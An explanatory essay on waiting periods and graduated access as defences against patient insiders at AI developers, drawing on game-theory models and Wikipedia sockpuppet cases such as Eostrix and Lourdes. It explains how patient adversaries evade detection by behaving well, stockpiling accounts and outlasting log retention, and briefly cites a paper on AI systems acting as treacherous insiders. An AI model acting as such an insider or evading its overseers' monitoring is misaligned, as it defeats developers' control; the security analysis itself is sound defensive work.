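# Waiting periods and graduated access as a defence against patient insiders in AI development

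## What a waiting period can and cannot filter out

A waiting period is a security rule that withholds some privilege from a person until a set time has passed. Employers hold sensitive files back from new staff, online communities keep new accounts away from contested pages, and open-source projects let newcomers propose changes long before letting them approve any. These delays are meant to give people who mean harm time to reveal themselves or lose interest. Some do, but people who are willing to wait are harder to filter out. This matters to AI developers, the organisations that train large AI models, because some of their staff can reach things that a thief or a hostile state would go to great trouble to get.

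Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The training pipeline is the data, code and machines a developer uses to train a model. Someone who can alter it can spoil a model or plant a hidden flaw in it. Oversight roles are jobs that check others' work or conduct, such as security, safety evaluation, audit and code review. A hostile person in an oversight role may only need to ignore someone else's theft.

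Research on waiting periods at AI developers is scarce. Most of the evidence comes from other settings, and some of the most useful thinking comes from economists and political scientists who were studying other problems. Any conclusion about AI developers is therefore an inference, and its reliability depends on how closely they resemble the settings studied.

### Gates and the people they face

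A time gate is a rule that withholds some access until a set period has passed, and sometimes until a person has also done a minimum amount of work. A time gate based on length of service with an organisation is a tenure requirement. Under graduated access, a person's access widens in steps as they serve longer or build a record.

How hard a gate is to pass depends largely on what it requires. A gate that requires only elapsed time is the weakest, because a newcomer can wait without doing anything, and one person can start several waiting periods at once. Online, people usually do this with sockpuppets, additional accounts whose owner hides the connection, often to evade a ban. Requiring some work makes the wait more demanding and leaves something others can inspect, though the work may be perfectly good. Graduated access adds a series of small tests, each with a little at stake. Many gates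 also end with someone, such as a manager or the maintainer of a software project, deciding that the newcomer is ready. A good judge may notice things that a record of time served doesn't show, but judges also get busy and tend to like people who have been helpful to them.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access in a way that could cause harm. The paper is mainly about AI systems that might behave like treacherous employees, but it starts from what personnel security professionals know about people. A patient insider behaves well until their legitimate access is worth abusing. Those who were hostile before joining are infiltrators, while those who joined in good faith and later became hostile or were recruited are turned insiders. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining,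 though the best infiltrators may never be discovered.

The distinction matters because a waiting period works against infiltrators, who have to wait out all of it. An engineer who turns in the sixth year of service honestly completed a two-year waiting period four years earlier, and one who turns in the tenth month has only fourteen months left to wait. Access also tends to grow without anyone deciding that it should, which security specialists call privilege creep. People keep old permissions when they change jobs and remember what they have learned, and an insider who has become active may engineer more access. The staff with the widest access are therefore often those whose waiting period ended longest ago.

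### Four effects of waiting

An infiltrator who has to wait for access gives up months that could have gone to another target, has to keep up a pretence, and may need a sponsor to pay for the wait. But one who draws a good salary in the meantime, as North Korean remote workers have done, may be better off with each month of waiting.

A wait also deters impatient people, such as a vandal who wants to make trouble tonight, a thief with a debt due next month, or a competitor who needs a secret this quarter. This is probably the main benefit of simple gates. But a wait sorts people by patience, not by intentions, so the hostile people who remain are the ones with time and backing, and they may well be the most dangerous. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them.

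A longer waiting period also gives others more chances to detect a hostile person. Detection still requires someone to be looking and some evidence to find.

Finally, a waiting period delays the first harm, which is useful but easy to overrate. Suppose one infiltrator joins an organisation each year, steals something as soon as access allows, and is never caught. A new two-year waiting period stops the thefts for two years, after which they resume at one a year. The delay is valuable to an organisation that uses it to build better defences. It doesn't leave the thief with an outdated model, because an infiltrator who completes the wait can steal whichever model is newest that day.

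Martin and Mercer divide personnel security measures into those that come before the decision to trust a person, such as vetting, and those that come after, such as monitoring. A waiting period postpones that decision for the most sensitive assets, so the first phase continues for months while the person is already at work. Whether the delay works as a check depends on what happens during those months.

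### A simple model of the adversary's choice

Suppose an adversary wants access that is granted only after a wait of T months. The prize, V, is what the access would be worth to them on the day they get it, and each month of waiting imposes a burden c. They discount the future by a factor d, between 0 and 1, so something a month away is worth d times what it would be worth today, and d = 1 means perfect patience. Each month they are found out with probability h, the detection rate, in which case they lose the prize and no longer bear c.

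Patience and survival combine into one number, q = d(1 − h), which is the share of the prize's value left after each month of waiting. Waiting out the gate is then worth

V qᵀ − c(1 − qᵀ)/(1 − q)

The first term is the prize, multiplied by q once for each month. The second is the sum of the monthly costs, c + cq + cq² and so on for T months. Later costs count for less because they are further off and because the adversary bears them only if still undetected. When d = 1 and h = 0, q equals 1 and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, so the costs have to be added directly. They total cT and the prize is not reduced, so waiting is worth V − cT. An adversary waits if the value of waiting exceeds that of their best alternative, which can be set to zero for simplicity.

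The formula leaves out punishment. A penalty F that follows detection during the wait has the same effect as raising the monthly cost by dhF. When h is zero, that addition is also zero, so fear of prison adds nothing to a wait during which nobody is likely to notice anything. The formula also assumes that V, c, d and h stay constant for the whole period, but in practice they change.

The table below shows the results for a 24-month gate. Its last column gives the smallest prize, in multiples of the monthly cost c, that makes waiting worthwhile.

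| Adversary | Chance of lasting 24 months undetected | Worth of the prize at the outset | Smallest prize worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient (d = 0.9), no detection | 100% | 8% of V | 115 months' cost |
| Fully patient, h = 5% | 29% | 29% of V | 48 months' cost |
| Fully patient, h = 1% | 79% | 79% of V | 27 months' cost |
| Fully patient, no detection | 100% | 100% of V | 24 months' cost |

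The gate appears to work against the impatient adversary because that adversary discounts the future at an extreme rate. A factor of 0.9 a month leaves only 28% of a prize's value after a year. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014), a model of when states use hidden means of attack, treats 0.9 a *year* as typical. At that rate the prize keeps 81% of its value after 24 months, so the gate does little to reduce its appeal.

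The cost of keeping an infiltrator in place won't deter a sponsor if the prize is large enough. If a fully patient sponsor spends $20,000 a month and the detection rate is 1%, the gate deters the sponsor only when the prize is worth less than about $550,000. Raising the detection rate to 5% raises that threshold to about $970,000. These numbers are invented, but if a leading model's weights are worth tens of millions of dollars, the assumptions could change considerably without affecting the conclusion.

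How much a longer gate helps depends on h, the monthly detection rate. Doubling the gate to 48 months lowers the fully patient adversary's chance of surviving to 62% if h is 1%, and to 9% if h is 5%. If h is zero, the chance stays at 100% however long the gate is. Halving the number of patient infiltrators who get through a two-year gate requires a detection rate of just under 3% a month throughout, against people who are trying not to attract attention.

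### Good conduct keeps the detection rate low

The main difficulty is that an organisation's detection rate varies with what the adversary does, and an adversary who is waiting does nothing wrong. They turn up, finish their work and follow the rules, and sensible adversaries follow the rules better than the average employee.

Many of the usual tools are meant to detect misconduct. Martin and Mercer list channels for colleagues to report unusual behaviour, software that flags odd patterns of computer use, and tools that detect data leaving the organisation. These may work well once somebody starts copying files, but during the waiting period there is no copying to detect. Martin and Mercer also warn that organisations mistake a lack of evidence of an insider for evidence that there is none, and say that practitioners still struggle to identify reliable signs that someone is becoming an insider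 threat.

A clean record may prove little about loyalty. Suppose one new employee in 1,000 is a fully patient infiltrator and the rest are honest. With a monthly detection rate of 5%, about one in 3,400 of those who remain after 24 months is an infiltrator, which is a real improvement. With a rate of 1%, the figure is about one in 1,270. With a rate of zero, it is still one in 1,000, and the employer has learned nothing about anyone's loyalty from two years of faultless work. The employer may have learned a lot about competence, but managers don't separate confidence in someone's competence from confidence in their loyalty.

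Information that doesn't depend on conduct at work can keep h above zero, such as a false identity that fails a second check, money with no visible source, or a link to a hostile service that turns up in somebody else's investigation. Employers usually look for such things once, before hiring. Continuous vetting replaces a check every few years with repeated automated checks on people who already hold access, so employers look again during the wait and after it. It also covers turned insiders, about whom there was nothing to find at hiring. A two-person rule doesn't depend on knowing who is hostile. It requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action together, so a single patient insider who has passed every gate still needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

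The size of h is hard to estimate in any real organisation, and the 1% and 5% above are illustrations. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on what causes people to become insiders "flimsy".

### Dues, credibility and small beginnings

Game theorists have studied versions of this problem since at least the 1970s, and their results differ depending on what the adversary can do after being found out.

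Making newcomers wait can deter people from cheating and then returning under a new name. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies online settings in which people can escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. Cooperation can survive there through a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned a good reputation. Anyone who cheats and returns must go through this again, but honest newcomers must go through it too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. The proof assumes a large population in which players meet at random, have finite lives and can change identities, and in which there is a small but lasting chance that somebody misbehaves by mistake.

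This is about the best theoretical case for a simple time gate, but it applies poorly to AI developers. Dues deter people who would cheat repeatedly for a small gain each time. In the formula above, with patience and no detection, a gate of T months stops anyone whose gain from each round of cheating is less than cT. The theorem concerns a society of many small dealings, whereas stealing a set of model weights is one very large dealing, after which the thief has no use for a second identity. Employers also check who people are, which makes a new identity harder to obtain than on an internet forum, though not impossible to fake.

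*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is a better guide to the adversary who keeps one identity and uses it well. It considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, when only actions can show reliability. Both friends and enemies become credible by consistently giving accurate information or doing useful service. An enemy therefore has a reason to be truly useful for a while and then "cash in" on the trust this earns. Because the service is real, an audit of an enemy's two years of good advice would find nothing wrong.

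That result assumes that motives are hidden and that an enemy can tolerate behaving as a friend would. If honest service hurt the enemy badly enough, they would betray early, and their record would distinguish them from friends. But for a spy in a software job, honest service is mostly ordinary paid work. Sobel's theory also describes an adversary who is an enemy from the start, so it applies less well to an insider who turns later, whose early good conduct was sincere.

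If good behaviour at low stakes proves little, an organisation might raise the stakes gradually and watch for betrayal. Joel Watson, another economist, has built a series of models on this idea. In the first, *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly choose how much to put at stake, while each decides privately whether to cooperate or betray. They start small and build up. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that well-meaning partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In its most efficient equilibria, the good and bad types separate quickly.

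*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) presents a later version that is closer to a workplace, in which a manager cannot tell whether a new employee will shirk. In each period the manager sets a level of trust between zero and one, and the employee then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both of them in proportion to the level, and the relationship continues. Betrayal gives the employee a one-off gain and the manager a loss, also in proportion to the level, and ends the relationship. Only the employee knows how large the gain would be. For good types, it is small enough that steady cooperation is worth more. Bad types all betray eventually, but the manager can influence when they do.

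Low stakes can lead a bad type to betray early, but only if the stakes will not soon be much higher. A manager who raises responsibilities quickly gives bad types a reason to wait until those responsibilities are worth abusing. Much also depends on what people expect. Using the same numbers, Hua and Watson construct two equilibria (sets of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone), one in which every bad type betrays in the first period and another in which none does until trust reaches its maximum in period 30. The manager prefers early betrayal if a betrayal harms the manager more than it benefits even the most tempted employee. That seems more likely than not when the asset is safety-critical, though this is a guess.

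The manager would not stick to the first equilibrium. In it, an employee who has cooperated once must be a good type, so the manager would want to skip straight to full trust. But a bad type who foresaw this would have cooperated too. When Hua and Watson require a plan that the manager never wants to revise midway, the relationship starts small and grows gradually to its maximum.

With the monthly cost left out, the simple formula shows roughly how slowly access must grow to make waiting unattractive. An adversary who could take something worth v today does better to wait a month if next month's access will be worth more than v/q. For the impatient adversary with q = 0.9, waiting is worthwhile if access grows faster than 11% a month. For a fully patient one with a 1% detection rate, growth of little more than 1% a month is enough. If the first step of a graduated scheme opens up 1% of the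 full prize, the scheme would have to run for 44 months to make betrayal at that step as attractive to the impatient adversary as waiting for the last. For a patient adversary, it would have to run for 90 months at a detection rate of 5%, and for 458 months at a rate of 1%, which is some 38 years, or about the length of a career.

So a patient infiltrator can work up through the levels of access. Two other assumptions in Hua and Watson's model don't fit an AI developer's assets well. The first is that the manager sees a betrayal as soon as it happens, whereas an insider who quietly copies a minor document can go undetected and keep gaining access. The second is that the manager can set trust at any level. Hua and Watson point out that if the only choice were between full trust and none, cooperation could not start at all if good types were rare enough. Work on a training pipeline divides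 fairly naturally into smaller and larger permissions, but access to a complete copy of the weights is closer to all or nothing. When the last level of access carries nearly the whole prize, graduated access is in effect a plain time gate.

Laboratory experiments that Hua and Watson review support starting small, because subjects build cooperation more readily when the stakes begin low and rise gradually. But those subjects were ordinary people learning whether to rely on each other, so they are a fair model of most new colleagues but not of an adversary with a sponsor.

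### Saving access for the right moment

The analysis so far assumes that the adversary takes the prize once it is within reach. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when someone with a hidden means of surprise should use it, and when they should save it for an event that may matter more. He groups together spies, double agents, cracked codes and new weapons because using any of them usually risks revealing it. Under his assumptions, the best policy is to keep the resource hidden until the stakes reach a threshold, then use it. He assumes, among other things, that the owner's choice does not affect the stakes and that the owner cares about the average outcome, not about risk as such.

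Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to attacks on computer systems, and expressly count an insider among the resources an attacker might hold. They describe a resource by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now. Let w be the yearly discount factor, p the chance that the stakes in a given year reach the owner's threshold, and G the average stakes in the years when they do. The resource is then worth

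pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

and the owner picks the threshold that makes this largest. A low threshold means frequent use for modest gains. A high one saves the resource for great occasions, at the risk that it dies unused.

Their example uses a die: each year the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. If Persistence is only 10%, the owner should use it at once whatever the stakes. If Persistence is 100%, the owner should wait for a 4 or better. Rare, very large prizes increase patience further. If the payoffs are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and Persistence is still 100%, the same equation raises the threshold from the fourth face of the die to the fifth, where the payoff is 16. Low Stealth also increases patience, because an owner who can use the resource only once has more reason to wait for high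 stakes. High Stealth reduces it, so a spy who can read files unnoticed has little reason to wait.

For the waiting insider in the earlier formula, Persistence is the chance of getting through a year of good behaviour undetected. It is 89% if the monthly detection rate is 1%, and 54% if the rate is 5%. In the game with the ordinary die, the insider facing 1% detection does best to hold out for at least a 3, and the one facing 5% for at least a 2. Better detection therefore catches more insiders and also leads the others to act when less is at stake. Although defenders may not want insiders to act sooner, a small betrayal discovered early is usually better for them than a large one later.

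The model assumes that an attacker knows today's stakes and the distribution of future stakes, but not when high stakes will come, can't influence the stakes, and can estimate both probabilities. An insider at an AI developer probably knows more than that. Staff tend to have some idea of when the next large AI model will be ready, and waiting is easier for someone who can see a valuable target coming than for someone who can't predict when one will appear.

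A waiting period delays an insider only if it lasts longer than the insider would have waited anyway. When stakes are constant, as Axelrod and Iliev suggest they are for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, the best policy is to use the resource as soon as possible. An insider in that position strikes soon after the waiting period ends, so the waiting period delays the attack. When the stakes are mostly modest but occasionally enormous, the insider may wait through a two-year period and several quiet years after it, in which case the waiting period has no effect. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their exposure by what they see in calm periods, because the attacker may be waiting for the calm to end.

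Axelrod notes in a footnote about treaties that negotiators can sometimes divide a withdrawal or a disarmament into stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side ever has much more to gain than usual by breaking the agreement. An organisation could try to design access in the same way, with no single permission worth far more than the others. It would first have to deal with the model weights, since one complete copy would give an insider most of what there is to gain.

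## Wikipedia's 30-day, 500-edit rule and the editors who outwait it

Since 2016, English Wikipedia has let accounts edit some of its most disputed pages only once they are 30 days old and have made 500 edits. The stakes are lower than at an AI developer, because editors can reverse most of the damage a bad editor does by restoring an old version of the page, whereas nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights. But Wikipedia's records are unusually open, and in 2025 some editors used them to count how long each account took to qualify and how many of those accounts administrators later blocked. Employers rarely publish similar data about their staff.

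Administrators are volunteers, elected by other editors, who can block accounts, delete pages and limit who may edit a page. The Arbitration Committee, a smaller elected panel, rules on disputes that other editors have failed to settle. A few trusted editors called checkusers can see technical data about accounts' edits, such as IP addresses, and use it to find sockpuppets.

### From emergency measure to everyday lock

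The rule came out of two bitter disputes, one over the Arab–Israeli conflict and one over articles about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video game world. The Arbitration Committee barred accounts below the 30-day, 500-edit threshold from both topics. In *Requests for comment/Extended confirmed definition*, a 2025 Wikipedia debate about the rule, a participant cited a warning from the time of those disputes. An editor called Guerillero had described the restriction as a "nuclear option" that had worked very well on Gamergate, guessed that fewer than 1% of accounts ever make 500 edits, and wondered whether the committee would eventually use it everywhere.

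Since 2016 Wikipedia's software has automatically given extended-confirmed status to each account that reaches 30 days and 500 edits, and administrators can lock a page so that only accounts with that status can edit it. In *Requests for comment/Extended confirmed protection policy*, which closed in August 2016, hundreds of editors debated when administrators should use this lock. The winning option allowed it against any kind of disruption once a weaker lock had failed. That option drew almost twice as many supporters as the two narrower options combined. HJ Mitchell, the administrator who summed up the debate, noted that many of those supporters wanted the lock used sparingly, and that at least one editor feared an "arms race" with disruptive people.

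By May 2025 the 30-day, 500-edit lock covered about 11,400 pages, roughly 7,800 of them articles. The weaker lock, which requires an account to be four days old and to have made ten edits, covered about 18,100 articles. Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log (2024) records administrators locking many pages related to the Arab–Israeli conflict, mostly with no end date, including those on Levantine cuisine, telephone numbers in Israel, the Assaf sheep and the Nile tilapia.

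Extended-confirmed status also gives access to discussions. Where the Arbitration Committee has imposed the rule on a whole topic, newer accounts may suggest changes and comment on an article's talk page, but may not join internal debates, such as those on whether to delete an article. The committee set these terms in a September 2021 motion, recorded in Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 13* (2021). Only accounts with the status can stand for administrator, according to Wikipedia's page on administrators. Wikipedia therefore graduates access through two automatic steps, followed by an election in which other editors judge the candidate.

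### Five hundred cheap edits

Most editors take longer to make 500 edits than to reach 30 days. The median account with extended-confirmed status took about a year to qualify. The waiting period delays only editors who make 500 edits in their first 30 days.

Some of these editors reach 500 edits by making changes that nobody needs. An account can adjust the formatting of hundreds of pages, and do it faster with a script. WhatamIdoing, the editor who opened the 2025 debate, pointed out that nobody with a large collection of sockpuppets will make 500 edits by hand for each one when an undeclared script can run a little longer. Others replied that such edits are easy to spot in bulk, and that a beginner who makes a thousand of them in a month is worth watching.

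Accounts prepared in advance are harder to notice. RoySmith, a checkuser, said that determined offenders create accounts in bulk and often keep them for years before use, and that there is also a market in old ones. Someone can let ten accounts age at the same time while using an eleventh, so if the eleventh is banned, they can switch to another with almost no wait.

### The proposal to triple the wait

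In May 2025 the editor WhatamIdoing proposed raising the waiting period from 30 days to 90 while keeping the 500-edit requirement. Arbitrators had already voted on the same change and not adopted it, largely because opponents thought the wider community should decide.

Two other editors had supplied most of the figures on which the case rested. Administrators had blocked more than a third of the accounts that made 500 edits in their first month, compared with about 13% of all extended-confirmed accounts. About 10% of the blocked accounts had qualified that fast, compared with 2.5% of the others. The table below applies these percentages to 1,000 extended-confirmed accounts.

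| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified within the first month | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Took longer | 117 | 848 | 965 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Administrators blocked 13 of the 35 fast accounts, or 37%. Those 13 made up 10% of the 130 blocked accounts. WhatamIdoing confused the two proportions when arguing that the change would affect very few good editors and "36% of 'bad actors'". The 36% is the share of fast accounts that administrators blocked.

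That 10% is also an imperfect measure of the proposal's reach, because a 90-day rule would delay accounts that qualify in their second or third month too. The debate contains no figure for how many blocked accounts did so, but about 10% of unblocked accounts had qualified by day 90. Out of every 1,000 extended-confirmed accounts, the rule would therefore have delayed 87 unblocked accounts in order to delay at least 13 blocked ones.

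A block is also imperfect evidence of bad faith, because administrators block people for many reasons, though nearly all the blocks in the data were indefinite. The absence of a block is even weaker evidence of good faith, since the most skilful sockpuppets are presumably still among the 870.

An editor called Pinguinn made a different objection, that the proposal relied on statistics it would itself change, a flaw the economist Robert Lucas had criticised in other policies. Sockpuppets rush to make 500 edits in 30 days because that is what the rule requires. Sean.hoyland, who had supplied some of the data, thought this a strong argument. He concluded from the figures only that a suspected sockpuppet is somewhat more likely to be one if it qualified quickly.

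On these figures, qualifying in the first month quadruples the odds of an eventual block. Impatient offenders stand out because they hurry, and one opponent of the change suggested keeping a watch list of accounts that qualify in under 45 days. A longer wait might remove this signal. If the wait were 90 days, the same people could make about one edit every four hours and look much more like everybody else. Hua and Watson's bad types likewise behave well while they expect a large reward soon.

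### Would two more months help?

The proposal failed, with 26 editors opposed and two in favour. The most common objection was that anyone willing to make 500 edits and wait a month would also wait three months. One opponent, ActivelyDisinterested, predicted a lull of 60 days while existing sockpuppets aged, after which new ones would qualify as regularly as before.

WhatamIdoing accepted this for the technically sophisticated, but argued that others would lose more. When checkusers find one sockpuppet, they often find the owner's others too, and administrators block the whole group. The owner then has to start over, and under the new rule would have to wait 90 days each time instead of 30. Some would get bored and find something else to do. Novem Linguae, another participant, added that a longer wait would have some effect, because making something harder always does.

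Both sides seem right about different people. A longer wait would bring only a temporary lull from people who keep a supply of accounts, but it would delay those who open a new account only after each block every time. It works against the second group only if they lose every account they own, because anyone with a single old account that the checkusers miss can return the same day. Nobody in the debate had figures on how many offenders give up between day 30 and day 90, which would settle the matter.

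MER-C objected that the proposal demanded no extra work. In the deterrence formula, it would lengthen the wait but leave the effort required each month close to zero. Some opponents therefore wanted to raise the number of edits, perhaps to 750 or 1,000. If sockpuppets made 1,000 useful edits before anyone caught them, Wikipedia would at least benefit from the work. WhatamIdoing replied that only about two-thirds of people who reach 500 edits ever reach 1,000, so the change would shut out about a third of the good editors, while a sockpuppet would just run its script for longer. Neither requirement separates honest from dishonest people very well, because a patient person can easily wait and a script can easily make the edits.

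To deal with the stockpiles, RoySmith suggested that the software look for dormant accounts and remove their extended-confirmed status, which any administrator could restore on request. WhatamIdoing asked what this would achieve if a polite message was enough to get the status back. RoySmith answered that having to ask would still be a small obstacle, and that at least a few people would then watch the account. This seems better than the longer wait because it makes a stockpile take some effort to maintain, though an owner could keep the status by making an occasional edit from each account.

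### A wait that outlasts the evidence

Many opponents worried more about detection than deterrence. After 90 days, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, deletes the technical traces that checkusers rely on.

Suppose the Arbitration Committee bans someone on 1 January and they open a new account the same day. Under the present rule, they can start editing a disputed topic in early February. If they make trouble there, a checkuser can compare the new account's connection records with those of the banned account, which are only a month old. Under a 90-day rule, the trouble would start in April, when the banned account's records would be gone and the checkuser would have nothing to compare the new ones with.

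In the simple model of a waiting adversary, the detection rate was constant. Here the rate drops partway through the wait because the evidence expires, so a longer waiting period can let more hostile people through undetected than a shorter one.

The practical importance of this is less clear than the opponents suggested. The Foundation's rules let checkusers keep information about known offenders for longer if they have good reason. As WhatamIdoing argued, finding all the sockpuppets someone is running now is often more useful than linking one of them to an old ban, and accounts in use at the same time leave traces at the same time. Besides, a careful banned editor can already wait 90 days before doing anything suspicious. The conflict is worst for people who would act as soon as they qualified, and they are also the people a waiting period delays most reliably. Neither of the two checkusers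 in the debate opposed the change on these grounds, though one, Barkeep49, suspected that it would lead to more dormant accounts and was unsure of the overall effect.

The expiry of the logs also makes one of the proposal's statistics hard to interpret. WhatamIdoing had noted that blocks for ban evasion become much less likely once an account reaches 90 days, apparently as a reason for setting the gate there. Another editor, asilvering, pointed out that the data needed to prove ban evasion disappears at the same point. The figures therefore can't show whether few evaders last that long or whether those who do are almost impossible to identify.

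Two participants preferred a 60-day gate, which would end before the logs expired. Keeping the logs longer instead would probably require a resolution of the Foundation's board, which RoySmith thought very unlikely. An AI developer has more control over how long it keeps security logs, within the limits of privacy law, so it could probably avoid the problem by keeping them longer than its longest waiting period.

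### What locked pages cost honest editors

Every gate also delays or turns away people who mean no harm, and researchers have tried to measure the effect on Wikipedia. In *Protection from Evil and Good*, Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) studied articles that editors had asked administrators to lock. They matched articles whose requests succeeded with similar ones whose requests failed, and followed the resulting 24,154 pairs for 13 weeks.

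The effects were small and depended on the article's initial quality. Among the weakest quarter of articles, a one-week lock lowered quality by about 4% of a standard deviation at first. Most of these articles recovered by week 12, but those locked for less than a week did not. The best quarter improved slightly over the same period, by about 6% of a standard deviation for one-week locks, but that estimate was not statistically significant. A further comparison suggested that the effects differed because good articles tended to deteriorate when administrators left them open, while poor ones improved.

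Ruprechter and colleagues studied only an article's first lock at the weaker, ten-edit level, and only if it lasted 91 days or less. The 500-edit lock excludes far more people and often has no end date, so its drawbacks are probably greater. The study's quality score is also a poor measure of what a patient sockpuppet might do, because it is based on counts of features such as sections, links and references, not on accuracy. An editor who slanted an article while adding many footnotes could well improve its score.

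Locks also change who edits a page. *Peer-Produced Moderation* (Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor, 2023) examined 108 locked articles about internet culture and found that 75–85% of the people who had edited them before the lock did not come back. Only about a quarter of an average article's editors were anonymous, so shutting out anonymous editors could not explain the whole loss. Some of it is presumably ordinary turnover, since many people edit an article once and move on. The total number of editors did not consistently rise or fall. A follow-up study, summarised in *Page Protection* (Ajmani, 2023), compared locked articles with similar unlocked ones and found that locks changed the number of editors greatly, but unpredictably and in either direction.

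There is less evidence on whether the 500-edit rule drives newcomers away from Wikipedia. Sean.hoyland had counted editors across thousands of articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and saw no sign of a decline in their number. But that count leaves out people who gave up at the first locked page. AlphaBetaGamma, a participant in the 2025 debate, said a 90-day rule would have made them quit when they were a beginner.

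JPxG, who opposed the longer wait, argued that the proposal's main statistic could support the opposite conclusion. If so many of the accounts that qualify quickly are sockpuppets, the threshold may already be too high, because the people most willing to meet it are those with previous experience and those being paid. This can happen even when a waiting period keeps some hostile people out. In a hypothetical case where a longer wait put off a third of honest newcomers and a tenth of hostile ones, fewer hostile people would get through, but their share of those who did would rise by roughly a third. The real proportions are unknown for both Wikipedia and employers, but an employer that adds a year's wait to an interesting job would probably lose some good applicants who have other offers.

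### Eostrix

The choice between a 30-day and a 90-day wait would have mattered little to the person behind an account called Eostrix. The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that an editor called Icewhiz received an indefinite ban on 1 October 2019 for harassment outside the site. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2021) indicates that the Wikimedia Foundation also banned Icewhiz. Eostrix appeared about two weeks after the first ban.

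Two years later, almost to the day, two administrators nominated Eostrix to join them. Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021) records the candidacy. Eostrix had made 22,000 edits, written a well-regarded article on a jade mine disaster, and spent much of their time on chores that administrators value, such as checking new pages and reporting vandals. They had also helped to investigate other people's sockpuppets. Asked what administrative work they planned to do, Eostrix said that seeing deleted edits would help in "detecting abuse patterns between accounts".

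The lead nominator was HJ Mitchell, who had summed up the 2016 debate on the extended-confirmed lock. Eostrix first approached him early in 2021, and he advised gaining more experience, especially in writing articles. Eostrix did so and came back months later. HJ Mitchell praised this in the nomination, and an honest candidate would have deserved the praise. The other nominator, Girth Summit, knew the account partly from sockpuppet investigations and had become a checkuser the day before writing in support of it. Eostrix accepted the nomination and stated that they had registered no other accounts.

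Voting opened on 17 October 2021. The first supporter said that Eostrix hadn't been around as long as some candidates, but that two years was still reasonable. Five of the first 17 supporters gave the nominators' judgement as a reason. The votes were therefore not fully independent, because several voters relied partly on the same two nominators, who were themselves relying on Eostrix's two years of good work.

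Early on 20 October the Arbitration Committee blocked the account Eostrix, whose request for adminship then stood at 123 in favour, one against and two neutral. The committee announced that private evidence, some from the checkuser tool, showed the account to be a sockpuppet of Icewhiz. It has not published that evidence. Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021) report in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* that the arbitrators were not unanimous. They also emailed Icewhiz, who would neither confirm nor deny the connection.

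Beeblebrox, an arbitrator, said that the attempt would probably have succeeded if one colleague had not "doggedly pursued this for quite some time". The candidacy then made the matter urgent. Members of an outside forum claimed that both accounts made the same rare mistake, writing "all be it" for "albeit", though it isn't clear whether this influenced the committee's decision. Icewhiz had been banned two years earlier, so the original account's traces should have expired long before unless somebody had kept them. Some editors proposed running technical checks on every candidate, but others answered that these would not have caught this one.

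One person who had suspicions and access to private data therefore exposed an editor who had gone undetected through a 30-day gate, two years of public work, and review by two experienced nominators and more than a hundred voters. That is somewhat encouraging, but it is hard to base a security policy on the hope that such a person will turn up.

A reader of Artoria2e5 and colleagues estimated that the attempt took more than 700 hours, allowing two minutes for each of the 22,000 edits, and wondered whether Wikipedia had got the better deal. Another reader replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that 84% of those were automated, which left about 48 hours of ordinary article writing. That figure is surely too low, because it excludes all the work outside articles. But even 700 hours is only about an hour a day for two years, and many honest volunteers spend that much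 time on Wikipedia because they enjoy it.

### Sockpuppets that became administrators

Others have got further than Eostrix. The Signpost's *Sockpuppeting administrator desysopped, banned* (2007) describes an administrator called Runcorn as at least the sixth to be involved in a sockpuppet case. Investigators had suspected some of the same person's accounts since 2005 but lacked firm evidence. The owner then used several accounts to vote in the same debates, and a checkuser who noticed one double vote found the rest. Runcorn and the related accounts had also cast six votes against another candidate for administrator, who finished with 69% support. Without those votes, the candidate would have had 75%, possibly enough to win. A person who controls several trusted accounts can thus influence who else gains trusted access.

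*Law affair* (Lokshin, 2009) recounts how an editor called The undertow, while serving a ban, opened a second account called Law and became an administrator with it. Several administrators, including the one who nominated him, knew who Law was and kept quiet, most of them seemingly out of friendship and a sincere belief that he had reformed. One arbitrator had known for months, and another had received a private tip in August and forgotten about it. Until the committee blocked the account on 30 September 2009, the organisation had gained practically nothing from what these members knew. *The Signpost* (2023) recalls that an arbitrator resigned the same year after colleagues learned that he had used an undisclosed account before joining the committee.

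*Admin bewilderingly unmasks self as sockpuppet of other admin* (Bri and JPxG, 2023) reconstructs the case closest to Eostrix, that of Lourdes. The person behind the account had run dozens of sockpuppets before 2009, then opened an account called Wifione and became an administrator with it in 2010. The Arbitration Committee banned Wifione in 2015 after finding that the account had been used to try to improve the online reputation of an Indian educational business. Late that year, the same person opened the account that became Lourdes. Lourdes stood for administrator in early 2017 and lost, then stood again in 2018 and won by 207 votes to 3.

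Lourdes was an administrator for about five years and carried out 2,282 administrative actions, most of which may have been proper. Bri and JPxG could not work out what the account's owner had been trying to achieve. Perhaps the owner only wanted to be an administrator again, in which case there was no later betrayal to catch.

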